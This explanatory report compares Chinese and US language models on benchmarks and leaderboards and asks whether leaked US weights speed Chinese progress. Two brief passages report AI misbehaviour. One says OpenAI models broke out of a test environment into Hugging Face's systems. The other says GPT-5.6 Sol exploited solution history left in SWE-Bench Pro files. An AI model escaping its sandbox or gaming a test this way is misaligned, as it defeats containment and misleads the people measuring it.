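# How close Chinese language models are to the frontier, and whether leaked US model weights speed them up

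## What the two questions ask, and the terms they need

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They take in text and produce text, and the newer ones also write software and work through long tasks on a computer. US companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the most capable models, and a larger and more changeable group of Chinese companies follows them. Published estimates of the gap differ a good deal. In May, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it at about eight months. In October 2026, Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, put it at 3 percent, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* put it at up to nine months.

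These figures measure different things, so all three could be right. Lea's 3 percent is the difference between two scores on one public ranking. CAISI's eight months is the time between the releases of US and Chinese models of about equal ability. The nine months is a projection by Tom's Hardware, which starts from an estimate of three to six months and assumes that US companies manage to stop Chinese companies from training on US models' answers.

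A separate question is whether Chinese developers have made progress by obtaining the weights of US models, through a leak or theft, and building on them. The size of the gap does not settle this, because a company could catch up through its own research, and a company with a stolen model could still trail, perhaps because the model is old or the company lacks the chips to do much with it.

### Weights, open and closed

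A language model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers called weights. The program cuts text into fragments, turns each fragment into a list of numbers, combines those numbers with the weights layer by layer, and calculates a probability for every fragment that could come next. The weights store what the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model.

Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each fragment of an enormous body of text from the text before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved them. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly but is a poor assistant.

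Later training changes the same weights. The developer shows the model examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets a goal, such as solving a maths problem, lets the model try many times, and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that US companies now use more than half of their computing resources for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Later training can improve a model somewhat without any new pretraining. Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai claimed much better scores for GLM-5.3 than for the version it released in June, though both use the same base model of roughly 700 billion weights.

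All this work produces a set of files. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion weights, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At one byte per weight, the files take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copying a model costs almost nothing compared with training it, which is why leaks and theft worry developers.

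An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only by sending requests through a service. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them and cut customers off. The publisher of an open-weight model gives up most of that control, since releasing the files makes it no easier to track their use or apply safeguards afterwards (Mint, *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills*, 2026).

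Open weights can still come with conditions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash under the MIT License, which permits commercial use, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. But Moonshot's own license for Kimi K3.1 Pro requires a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign an agreement with Moonshot first. Open weights also don't imply open training data. Someone who downloads a model gets the result of the training but may learn little about the text and experiments that went into it.

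### How a capability can pass from a US developer to a Chinese one

The simplest way for US model weights to reach a Chinese developer is publication. US companies also release open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma series, and a Chinese developer can download these without breaking any rules. It then has the full weights, a license to use them and any documentation released with them.

In a leak, outsiders gain access to the weights against the developer's wishes, but not through a known targeted theft. A tester with early access might repost the files, or an engineer might leave a storage server unprotected. The recipient again holds the full weights and can run and retrain the model, but has no license and perhaps no documentation. If the files circulate publicly, rivals and other researchers can get them too.

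Weight theft is the deliberate taking of weights by an intruder or an insider. The thief also gets the full weights, possibly those of a model that the developer has not yet released or never meant to publish. Depending on how far the intrusion went, the thief might also get training code or research notes. The thief has reason to keep quiet and the victim may not notice, so the public record of thefts could be less complete than the record of public leaks.

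In distillation, by contrast, the recipient never gets the weights. It sends questions to a "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model on the answers. Companies also commonly use distillation on their own models. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples that its most powerful model had produced, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, Hindustan Times reports. But distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times.

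Public debate often lumps these routes together as "copying" or "stealing". In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities", according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Beijing rejected the claims. Even if the accusation is entirely true, it is not evidence of a leak, because distillation on any scale is possible without US weights leaking.

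### Score gap and lag

A score gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same test on the same date. A lag is the time between a US model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model matching it. For example, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as US models did six and a half months earlier.

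The gap in months and the gap in points can change separately. Suppose the US frontier, meaning the most capable US models at a given date, starts at 100 points on an invented test. It gains 1 point a month in the first year and 2 points a month in the second. The best Chinese model always scores exactly what the US frontier scored six months earlier.

| Month | US frontier | Best Chinese model | Score gap | Lag |
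|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 106 | 100 | 6 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 112 | 106 | 6 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 124 | 112 | 12 points | 6 months |
| 24 | 136 | 124 | 12 points | 6 months |

The score gap equals the lag multiplied by the average speed of US progress over the period of the lag. When that speed doubles and the lag stays the same, the gap doubles. At month 18, one newspaper could therefore report that the US lead had doubled, because it measured the lead in score, while another that measured it in time could report no change.

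The opposite happens on a test with a maximum score. Suppose the US frontier scores 60, 80, 90 and 95 percent at six-month intervals and the Chinese models again follow one interval behind. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 10 and then to 5, but the lag stays at six months. A narrowing gap on such a test may be due more to a shortage of hard questions than to Chinese models catching up.

The percentage gap between two models depends on the scale used to score them. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that the leading US model scored 65 and the leading Chinese model 47 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. The Chinese score was about 28 percent lower. A month earlier, Lea had found a gap of 3 percent on a different ranking, though the models had also changed between the two comparisons.

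A lag is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on release dates and on which models a study counts as the frontier. Companies can use a model internally for months before they release it, and CAISI's figure covers only publicly released models. No one can measure the lag behind today's best US model until a Chinese model equals it.

### The main Chinese developers

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies releasing competitive models, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. Six developers matter most for this report.

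- DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash on September 10 with open weights and revised it in October; at the September launch a V4.1-Pro was still to come.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes Qwen, the most downloaded family of open-weight models in the world. It did not publish the weights of its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, which it launched in November, though it promised smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.
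- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and published the weights on November 4.
- Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series. The weights of GLM-5.3 are public. For the newer GLM-5.4 the company promises them once it has finished its safety work and gives no date, as Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports.
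- Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025. Its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro is one of the cheapest large models to run per task, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot, which has about 380 million monthly users by 80,000 Hours' count. Neither the 3 percent nor the eight months rests on a ByteDance model.

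Which Chinese model is best thus changes over time, and a model can fall in rank without getting any worse. Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world in July. By September it had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models, The Korea Times reports.

"Chinese" and "open-weight" are also less interchangeable than they used to be. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months by comparing open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 with closed frontier models, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A similar comparison of open-weight models in November would leave out Qwen4-Max and GLM-5.4, so it might miss Chinese companies' best models.

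### What would count as evidence

Nobody has set how small a lag must be for a follower to count as close. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and getting no clear answer. It seems more useful to ask how good the evidence for a given lag is. The best evidence would come from a tester with no stake in the result who runs US and Chinese models under the same conditions on many tests. Some of these would be held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public, because a model may have seen public questions during training, a problem known as contamination. The result can depend heavily on who does the testing. DeepSeek's own scores for its V4 Pro model implied a lag of about two months, while CAISI found a lag of eight. A claim of closeness should also hold across several kinds of task, and still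 hold after the next round of US releases.

A claim that leaks accelerated Chinese development needs different evidence. Someone would have to show that a Chinese developer had the weights of a particular US model. That evidence could come from a traced intrusion, an insider's confession, or the weights themselves. If a company lightly retrains a leaked model and publishes the result, the new weights will match the original's far more closely than a separately trained model's would, and anyone with both files can check. This check is harder for a stolen closed model, because outsiders don't have the original weights.

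Similar answers are much weaker evidence. Hindustan Times notes that Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but a model could also do this after being distilled from Claude's answers or pretrained on text that included chatbot conversations posted online.

Proof that a Chinese developer possessed leaked US weights would not show that they sped up its progress. The US model would also have to be better in some important respect than what the developer already had, and the developer would have to have used it. The hard part is estimating when the developer would have reached the same level without the leak, through its own research, published US weights and distillation. A sudden improvement soon after a known leak would be some evidence of a speed-up, but it would look the same on a leaderboard as an improvement from any of those other sources.

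## Leaderboards that list only open-weight models

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a common set of tests. Some list only open-weight models, and Chinese models have often led these since late 2023. The strongest US models are closed and do not appear on these lists, so a Chinese model can rank first and still be far behind the frontier.

### How the Open LLM Leaderboard worked

The best-known list of this kind was the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face, whose website hosts millions of models for download, launched it in the summer of 2023, according to the podcast Latent Space. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* recounts that the company's staff had tried to reproduce the published scores of several models and found it nearly impossible. Developers had published scores without the code used to produce them, and had often used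 prompts and settings that suited their own model. Hugging Face decided to run every model itself, with the same questions in the same order.

Anyone could enter a model by publishing its weights on Hugging Face's site and submitting it. Hugging Face then ran the tests on its computers and published the scores. Each entry referred to one exact version of the model's files, according to Hugging Face's *How to submit models on the Open LLM Leaderboard*. Outsiders could repeat a run, since Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* gives the command, the testing program and the number of chips.

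The leaderboard used four tests at first and later six, which covered grade-school science (ARC), common sense (HellaSwag and Winogrande), exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) and grade-school maths (GSM8K). All the questions were public.

A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on how the tester determines its answer. The tester can have the model write an answer and check the letter, or can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers and take the highest. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares such methods on MMLU. Meta's LLaMA-65B got 63.7 percent with written answers but 48.8 percent when the program compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. Falcon-40B got 57.1 and 52.7 percent, so which model ranked higher depended on the method. Hugging Face then moved to an updated program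 whose results matched those of MMLU's creators.

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests because models had reached human level on several, some models showed signs of having trained on the questions, and MMLU contained errors. The new tests were GPQA (PhD-level science), MATH (the hardest problems from a collection of high-school maths competitions), MuSR (puzzles about a thousand words long), IFEval (following precise instructions), BBH (23 difficult reasoning and knowledge tasks), and MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU with ten options per question).

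Hugging Face also began to correct the scores for guessing:

corrected score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

On a test with four options, a model that guesses at random gets 25 percent on average, so a raw score of 25 becomes 0 and a raw score of 40 becomes 20. The list ranked models by the average of their corrected scores.

The new version lasted less than a year. In March 2025 burtenshaw, a Hugging Face employee, announced its retirement and recommended other groups' leaderboards. By then Hugging Face had tested over 11,000 models, according to its *OpenEvals* page.

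### The Chinese models that led it

The startup 01.AI uploaded Yi-34B on November 2, 2023, and the model was at the top of the leaderboard three days later, according to Yicai Global's *Kaifu Lee’s 01.AI Becomes Unicorn, Debuts ChatGPT-Like Model, Report Says*. Yi-34B, which uses the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, led the category for pretrained models, meaning those without later training. It scored 70.72, ahead of a Llama model twice its size and Falcon-180B, which was five times its size, TMTPost (2023) reported. No Chinese model had led the list before, according to Pandaily's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI Releases A Large-scale Model Yi-34B Worth Over $1 Billion*.

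When the revised list opened in June 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct was first with an average score of 43.02, and Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct was second with 36.67. Hugging Face's announcement shows five Chinese models in the top ten, three from Alibaba and two from 01.AI, though The Star (2024) counted four.

### Why first place does not measure the gap

Tom's Hardware wrote in a headline about the new list that "major US competitors have worsened". The US models had not changed, but the tests were harder and the scoring was stricter. Slashdot's *Chinese AI Tops Hugging Face's Revamped Chatbot Leaderboard* (2024) mentioned only in brackets that the list excluded closed models such as ChatGPT.

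When a Chinese model has the highest score on a leaderboard that lists only open-weight models, it did better on those tests than every other open-weight model the host ran. That doesn't show it has caught up with the best US models, which are closed and therefore not on the list. To compare them, someone would have to run the closed models on the same tests.

Suppose a leaderboard lists the scores of ten open-weight models on a test. Model Q, from a Chinese company, scores 70, the best US open-weight model scores 66, and the other eight score lower. The leaderboard leaves out eight closed US models. The table shows three possible sets of scores for them.

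| Scores of the eight closed models | Q's rank among the 10 open models | Q's rank among all 18 | Q compared with the best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 to 74 | 1st | 9th | 4 points behind |
| 80 to 95 | 1st | 9th | 25 points behind |
| 60 to 68 | 1st | 1st | 2 points ahead |

The published list is the same in all three cases. Q's rank among all models is more informative, but it still does not show whether the gap is 4 points or 25.

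Companies also choose which models to publish, so the list is far from a random sample of each country's work. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, points out that most Chinese developers publish their weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their flagships closed. An open-only list therefore tends to compare some of China's best models with whichever models US companies choose to release. If a US company stopped releasing open-weight models, the Chinese lead on the list would grow even if nothing changed at the frontier.

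Yi-34B shows how large the difference can be. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, and its *Yi-34B* page ranks the model fifth of the 33 Epoch AI tracked at the time of release. Yi-34B scored 117, while OpenAI's GPT-4, released almost eight months earlier, scored 126. On MMLU alone, Yi-34B got 76 percent and GPT-4 got 86 percent.

Similarly, in the month when Qwen2 led Hugging Face's list, it ranked 15th on Chatbot Arena, which ranks open and closed models by users' votes (Willison, 2024, *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*). The top open-weight model there was Llama 3, in 11th place, so a different kind of test also changed the order of the open models.

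Leaving out closed models can also hide how small a gap is. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports Arena scores from December 4, 2025. Among open-weight models, 22 releases from five Chinese developers ranked above the best US one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. When closed models were included, Google, xAI and OpenAI scored higher than the best Chinese models, but by so little that the ranking listed them all as tied for first place.

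In August 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said of Chinese developers, "They’re clearly dominating on open models right now", but he predicted only that they might dominate the frontier by the end of 2027 (Stan, 2026, *American models broke into Hugging Face*). His company makes its money from open models, so he has an interest in that prediction.

### Why Hugging Face could not simply add closed models

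In the forum thread *Tweaks / improvements*, a user suggested testing a few top closed models to show how much room for improvement was left, but the maintainers refused. Hugging Face's *FAQ* explains that the company reran every test on its own computers, which it couldn't do with closed models, and that closed services change unpredictably.

A tester without the weights has to send each question to the company that runs the model. For public questions, the main drawback is cost. Sending unpublished questions is riskier because the company then has a copy, and the tester must trust it not to train on them.

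Closed services also do not always provide the answer probabilities that some scoring methods need. This is the easiest problem to solve, since the tester can have all the models, open and closed, write their answers instead. In Hugging Face's comparison, LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 percent with written answers and 63.6 percent when the program compared the probabilities of the four answer letters.

Changing versions are a harder problem. A company can replace the model behind a service and keep the name, so a score from March may not hold in June. Testers can record the date and ask for a fixed version if the company offers one, but nobody can repeat the test once the company withdraws that version. Researchers can keep their own copy of an open-weight model, which the European Open Source AI Index describes as a critical safeguard for reproducible research.

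The company may also add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, to every request, or run filters that block certain questions and answers. Hugging Face ran into such filters in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into its systems. Its staff tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial US models, but the filters blocked their requests because the logs contained live attack code. The staff instead ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, Stan reports. On a cybersecurity test, refusals like these would count as wrong answers even if the model behind the filter could have answered correctly. A tester can count refusals separately, but only the company can switch off the filters or disclose the system prompt. Unless it does, the score measures the service as a whole, which may be what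 a customer wants to know but could understate what the model can do.

### Public questions and repeated submissions

Developers can train a model on public test questions by accident or deliberately. Hugging Face found that some training datasets included GSM8K and TruthfulQA. A model trained on these datasets may reproduce answers that it could not have worked out. Users could flag a model they suspected of contamination, but contamination is hard to prove when the training data is secret.

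Testers can measure contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. If a model gets 80 percent on the old questions and 70 on the new ones, the drop might come from contamination, but the new questions might also be harder. The tester therefore also needs models that cannot have seen either set. If those models score the same on both, the first model's ten-point drop probably comes from contamination.

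Hugging Face replaced its tests without such a comparison and published no estimate of how many points contamination had added. It noticed that some models with high scores on GSM8K scored close to zero on the new maths test. Memorized answers would explain this, but so would the difficulty of the new problems. The new test also required a very specific answer format, and some chat models scored lower than the models they were built from, apparently because the chat models wrote too much.

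The effect of one scoring fault is better documented. In February 2025 Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions because its program had rejected correct maths answers over their formatting, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. The average maths score rose by 4.66 percentage points, and some models moved more than 200 places overall. Maths was one of six tests, so a change of that size moves the overall average by less than a point. That can change the order of models with nearly equal scores, but a typical correction would not have closed the six-point gap between Qwen2 and Llama 3. Scoring faults could hurt Chinese models as well. The first version of the list cut off answers to GSM8K at a colon, so several models, mostly from 01.AI, scored zero on it.

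Easy resubmission causes a different distortion. Users sometimes submitted many variants of a model at once, and the luckiest one got the attention. Suppose 100 variants would each get 70 percent right in the long run. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 1.4 points in either direction. If chance affected each variant independently, the best of the 100 would score between 73 and 74. Variants of one model tend to miss the same questions, so the real gain would be smaller. But a developer can keep altering and resubmitting the top scorer, gaining a little each time without making the model more useful.

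Something like this may have happened near the top of the first list. Hugging Face says some leading models went through more than 20 rounds of retraining and merging. In its data on record scores for the ARC test, small teams' variants hold the later records. The last record is 79.86, set by "free-evo-qwen72b-v0.8-re", just ahead of another team's 79.78. The model's name suggests that the team started from Alibaba's Qwen-72B. It's unclear whether such a record should count as progress and, if so, whether it should count as Chinese progress.

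Developers of closed models can do this too on leaderboards that include their models, and open-weight developers also do it there. Willison cites a study that found Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before it released Llama 4.

### Closed Chinese models

An open-only list can also understate China's capabilities. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Baidu, the search company, kept its flagship models closed until it published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Open-only lists could not include Baidu's best models before then.

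The same problem has returned with Qwen4-Max and GLM-5.4, which were both still closed in November 2026. In the example above, if model Q's developer also had a closed model that scored 85, the list would still show 70 as the best Chinese result.

Leaderboards that list only open-weight models make China look stronger by leaving out closed US models, but they also leave out closed Chinese models, which has the opposite effect. The US omissions have probably mattered more so far, because until recently most leading Chinese developers released the weights of their best models. That becomes less certain as more Chinese flagship models stay closed.

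### What open rankings and download counts can show

Open-only rankings show who makes the best open-weight models, at least on the chosen tests. That matters to a company that wants to run a model on its own computers or adapt it. By late 2025, Chinese developers were clearly ahead, since a lead of 22 releases is unlikely to come from one lucky submission.

Download counts show which open-weight models people choose. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads between February 2025 and February 2026, and US models for 36.5 percent, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, which cites Hugging Face's own report. Meinhardt and colleagues give much lower shares for the year to August 2025, 17.1 percent for China and 15.8 percent for the United States. The two sources may count downloads differently, so the rise from 17 to 41 percent is not a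 reliable measure of growth. In both, China's share is roughly a tenth larger than the US share.

Alibaba accounts for much of this. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Hugging Face counted 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Developers also build new models from Qwen. In March, Luong put the number of these at over 100,000, and by August Alibaba claimed more than 300,000.

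Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, though. One company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while another may download the same files every time it starts a server. The totals also depend on a small share of models, since 1.5 percent of the model pages on Hugging Face account for 99.2 percent of all downloads, according to baeke.info (2026). And many downloads are of modified copies. Hugging Face (2026) found that independent developers, many of whom compress or adapt other people's models, now account for 39 percent of downloads, up from 17 percent before 2022. If an American hobbyist uploads a compressed Qwen model, its downloads could be counted as either American or Chinese.

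Popularity is also a poor guide to capability. Meinhardt and colleagues write that users liked DeepSeek's V3 and R1 because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even though they were not the best at everything. Download counts also leave out closed models, which can't be downloaded, however many people use them.

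## Developers' own scores and public rankings of all models

Comparisons that include the closed US models come mainly from the score tables developers publish when they release a model and from independent groups that rank models from many companies. In these comparisons, Chinese models have ranged from first place to 28 percent behind in 2026.

### What DeepSeek and Moonshot claim

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on the model it previewed in April, puts V4-Pro about three to six months behind the best US models. That estimate comes from reasoning tests, on which V4-Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. V4-Pro also trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on knowledge tests. On agent tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, DeepSeek rated it slightly worse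 than the best closed models. CAISI's tests put V4-Pro eight months behind.

By September DeepSeek was claiming stronger results. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the new model solves 74.2 percent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 74.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 73.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On this one test DeepSeek's model is no longer behind, though its 0.2-point lead over Claude Opus 5 could easily be chance.

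Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), published when the model launched in July, lists 35 test results for K3 and its main rivals. K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them, lower on 22 and the same on one. It scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, lower on 14 and the same on one, and Sol had no score for the remaining test. The Decoder counted about seven tests on which K3 ranked first among all the models. Moonshot wrote that K3's overall performance "still trails" both Fable 5 and Sol.

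### How the choice of tests shapes a table

A count of wins depends on which tests the developer includes. The blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of Moonshot's 35 results are for vision or agent tasks. None of the 35 covers long documents, cybersecurity or serious mathematics. Sorting K3's results against Sol by Moonshot's own categories shows how much the choice of tests matters.

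| Category | Results | K3 ahead of Sol | K3 behind Sol | Tied or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent tasks | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Vision | 12 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

K3 beat Sol in 19 of the 34 comparisons, or 56 percent. If each category counted equally, its share of wins would be 47 percent, because it lost all three comparisons in the smallest category. Five tests appear twice, once with tools and once without. Five of K3's 19 wins were by less than one point.

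Moonshot included three of its own tests in the table. K3 beat Fable 5 on two of them and Sol on only one, so Moonshot doesn't seem to have used them to skew the table in K3's favor.

The scores also came from different test set-ups. An agent test needs a harness, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Moonshot often ran K3 in its own harness and took rivals' scores from other companies or public leaderboards. The choice of harness made little difference on DeepSWE, where K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's harness and 67.3 in another. But on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Moonshot first listed Fable 5 at 84.6, which put it 3.7 points behind K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the longer table that accompanies the weights, lists Fable 5 at 88.0, which reduces K3's lead to 0.3 points.

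Safety filters can also lower a US model's score. When Fable 5's filters block a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Moonshot disclosed that this happened on 35 percent of the tasks in its run of SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs. K3 beat Fable 5 in that run by 42 to 35, but the gap may reflect the filters more than a difference in programming ability.

### Effort settings and token use

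Many newer models have an effort setting that controls how much reasoning text they write before answering. Moonshot ran K3 and most of its rivals at their maximum settings, but the maximum doesn't mean the same amount of computing for every model. The AI commentator Zvi reports in *On Kimi K3* that K3 typically used many more tokens, or fragments of text, than Fable 5 and Sol did in similar tests. K3 may therefore need more text than its rivals to reach a similar score, which a table of scores doesn't show.

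A model's effort setting can change its score by more than the gap between two companies' models. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests models on data work for businesses. K3 scored 12.5 at low effort, 22.6 at high and 28.4 at its maximum. Claude Opus 5.5, a US model released two months after K3, scored 32.6 at low effort and 59.5 at extra-high. K3 trails by 31 points when both models are at their top settings, but by only 4 points when K3 at its maximum is compared with Opus 5.5 at low effort.

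Higher effort settings don't always raise scores, though. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at different effort settings. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at the next higher setting. They ran each task only once, so chance may explain the drop. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 59.9 to 56.1.

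Extra effort can also help a model find shortcuts. Sun and colleagues found that the files for SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, included a history that could reveal the correct solution. Sol looked up the solution on 16 percent of tasks at low effort and on 75 percent at its highest tested setting. After they removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's score at that highest setting fell from 77 to 59 percent. All eight models, Chinese and US, scored lower on the corrected test at their highest settings. A developer that reports results from the original test could therefore unintentionally overstate its model's ability.

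### How three public rankings work

Developers don't choose the tests in independent rankings. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor writes a prompt and gets answers from two models that the site picks, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only afterwards, so that a company's reputation doesn't influence the vote.

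Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians first used for contests such as sports matches. For models A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the probability that a visitor prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A model with a 40-point lead should win about 56 percent of votes, and one with a 100-point lead about 64 percent. A program finds the ratings that make the actual record of votes most probable. Beating a strong model therefore raises a rating more than beating a weak one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the formula can compare two models that have never met directly by using opponents they share.

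The ratings measure which answers visitors like. They work well for web pages, which visitors can try out, but less well for long proofs or security audits, where many visitors can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one.

LiveBench instead scores models out of 100 on questions with known correct answers. The questions change regularly, which makes it less likely that a model was trained on them. But one model's May score and another's October score may come from different questions, so only scores from the same version of LiveBench are comparable.

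The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores, and Artificial Analysis chooses both the tests and the weights. In July, agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58 percent of the total, according to scaling01. Suppose the other 42 percent measured factual knowledge. A model that scored 80 on tasks and 50 on knowledge would get 67.4, and a model that scored 70 and 60 would get 65.8. Swapping the weights would put the second model ahead, 64.2 to 62.6. scaling01 considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability.

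### What the rankings have shown in 2026

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best Chinese model 2.7 percent behind the best US one on Arena. A percentage of an Arena rating has no clear meaning, because Arena's formula uses only the difference between ratings. For example, a model with 1,460 points is 2.7 percent behind one with 1,500. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent, but the formula would still predict the same votes. The share of votes is more informative, and a model with a 40-point lead wins about 56 percent of them.

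Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence uses LiveBench to measure the gap between Chinese and US models. The gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months, then fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, after DeepSeek had released V4.1-Flash, Lea put it at 3 percent. V4.1-Flash ranked sixth in the world, and only three of the 15 models on the list were Chinese, Mint reports.

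Kimi K3 did best just after its release in July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers on Arena preferred it to every leading US model for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), and that it tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in the broader text ranking. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was third, behind Fable 5 and Sol.

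scaling01 used that index to estimate K3's lag. K3's score fell between those of Opus 4.8, released 49 days before it, and Fable 5, released 37 days before it. That puts K3 between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind. When scaling01 fitted curves to the scores of successive US and Chinese models, the lag came out at 2.9 months. The larger number allows for the possibility that K3 was an unusually good release.

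The Korea Times reported that K3 had dropped to ninth by mid-September. In November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the highest-scoring Chinese model on the index, with 47 points, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65.

| Date in 2026 | Ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Arena | Best Chinese model 2.7 percent behind |
| May | LiveBench | 9 percent behind |
| June | LiveBench | 6 percent behind |
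| July | Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 third |
| September | Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 ninth |
| October | LiveBench | 3 percent behind |
| November | Artificial Analysis | 47 against 65, or 28 percent behind |

The rows don't form a single trend, because they come from different rankings and concern different models.

Even Artificial Analysis's scores are not all comparable. In the spring, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60 on a ten-test version of the index, according to *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*. Moonshot's newer and much larger K3.1 Pro scored only 47 in November, probably because the index had become harder.

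The change of version also affects the gap, which grew from 10 percent in the spring to 28 percent in November. Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis changed its method shortly before the November comparison, and that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the tests it added. One of these tests measures how often a model makes things up. Better US models also widened the gap. Separating the two effects would require scoring the spring models on the November version.

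### How a maximum score hides differences

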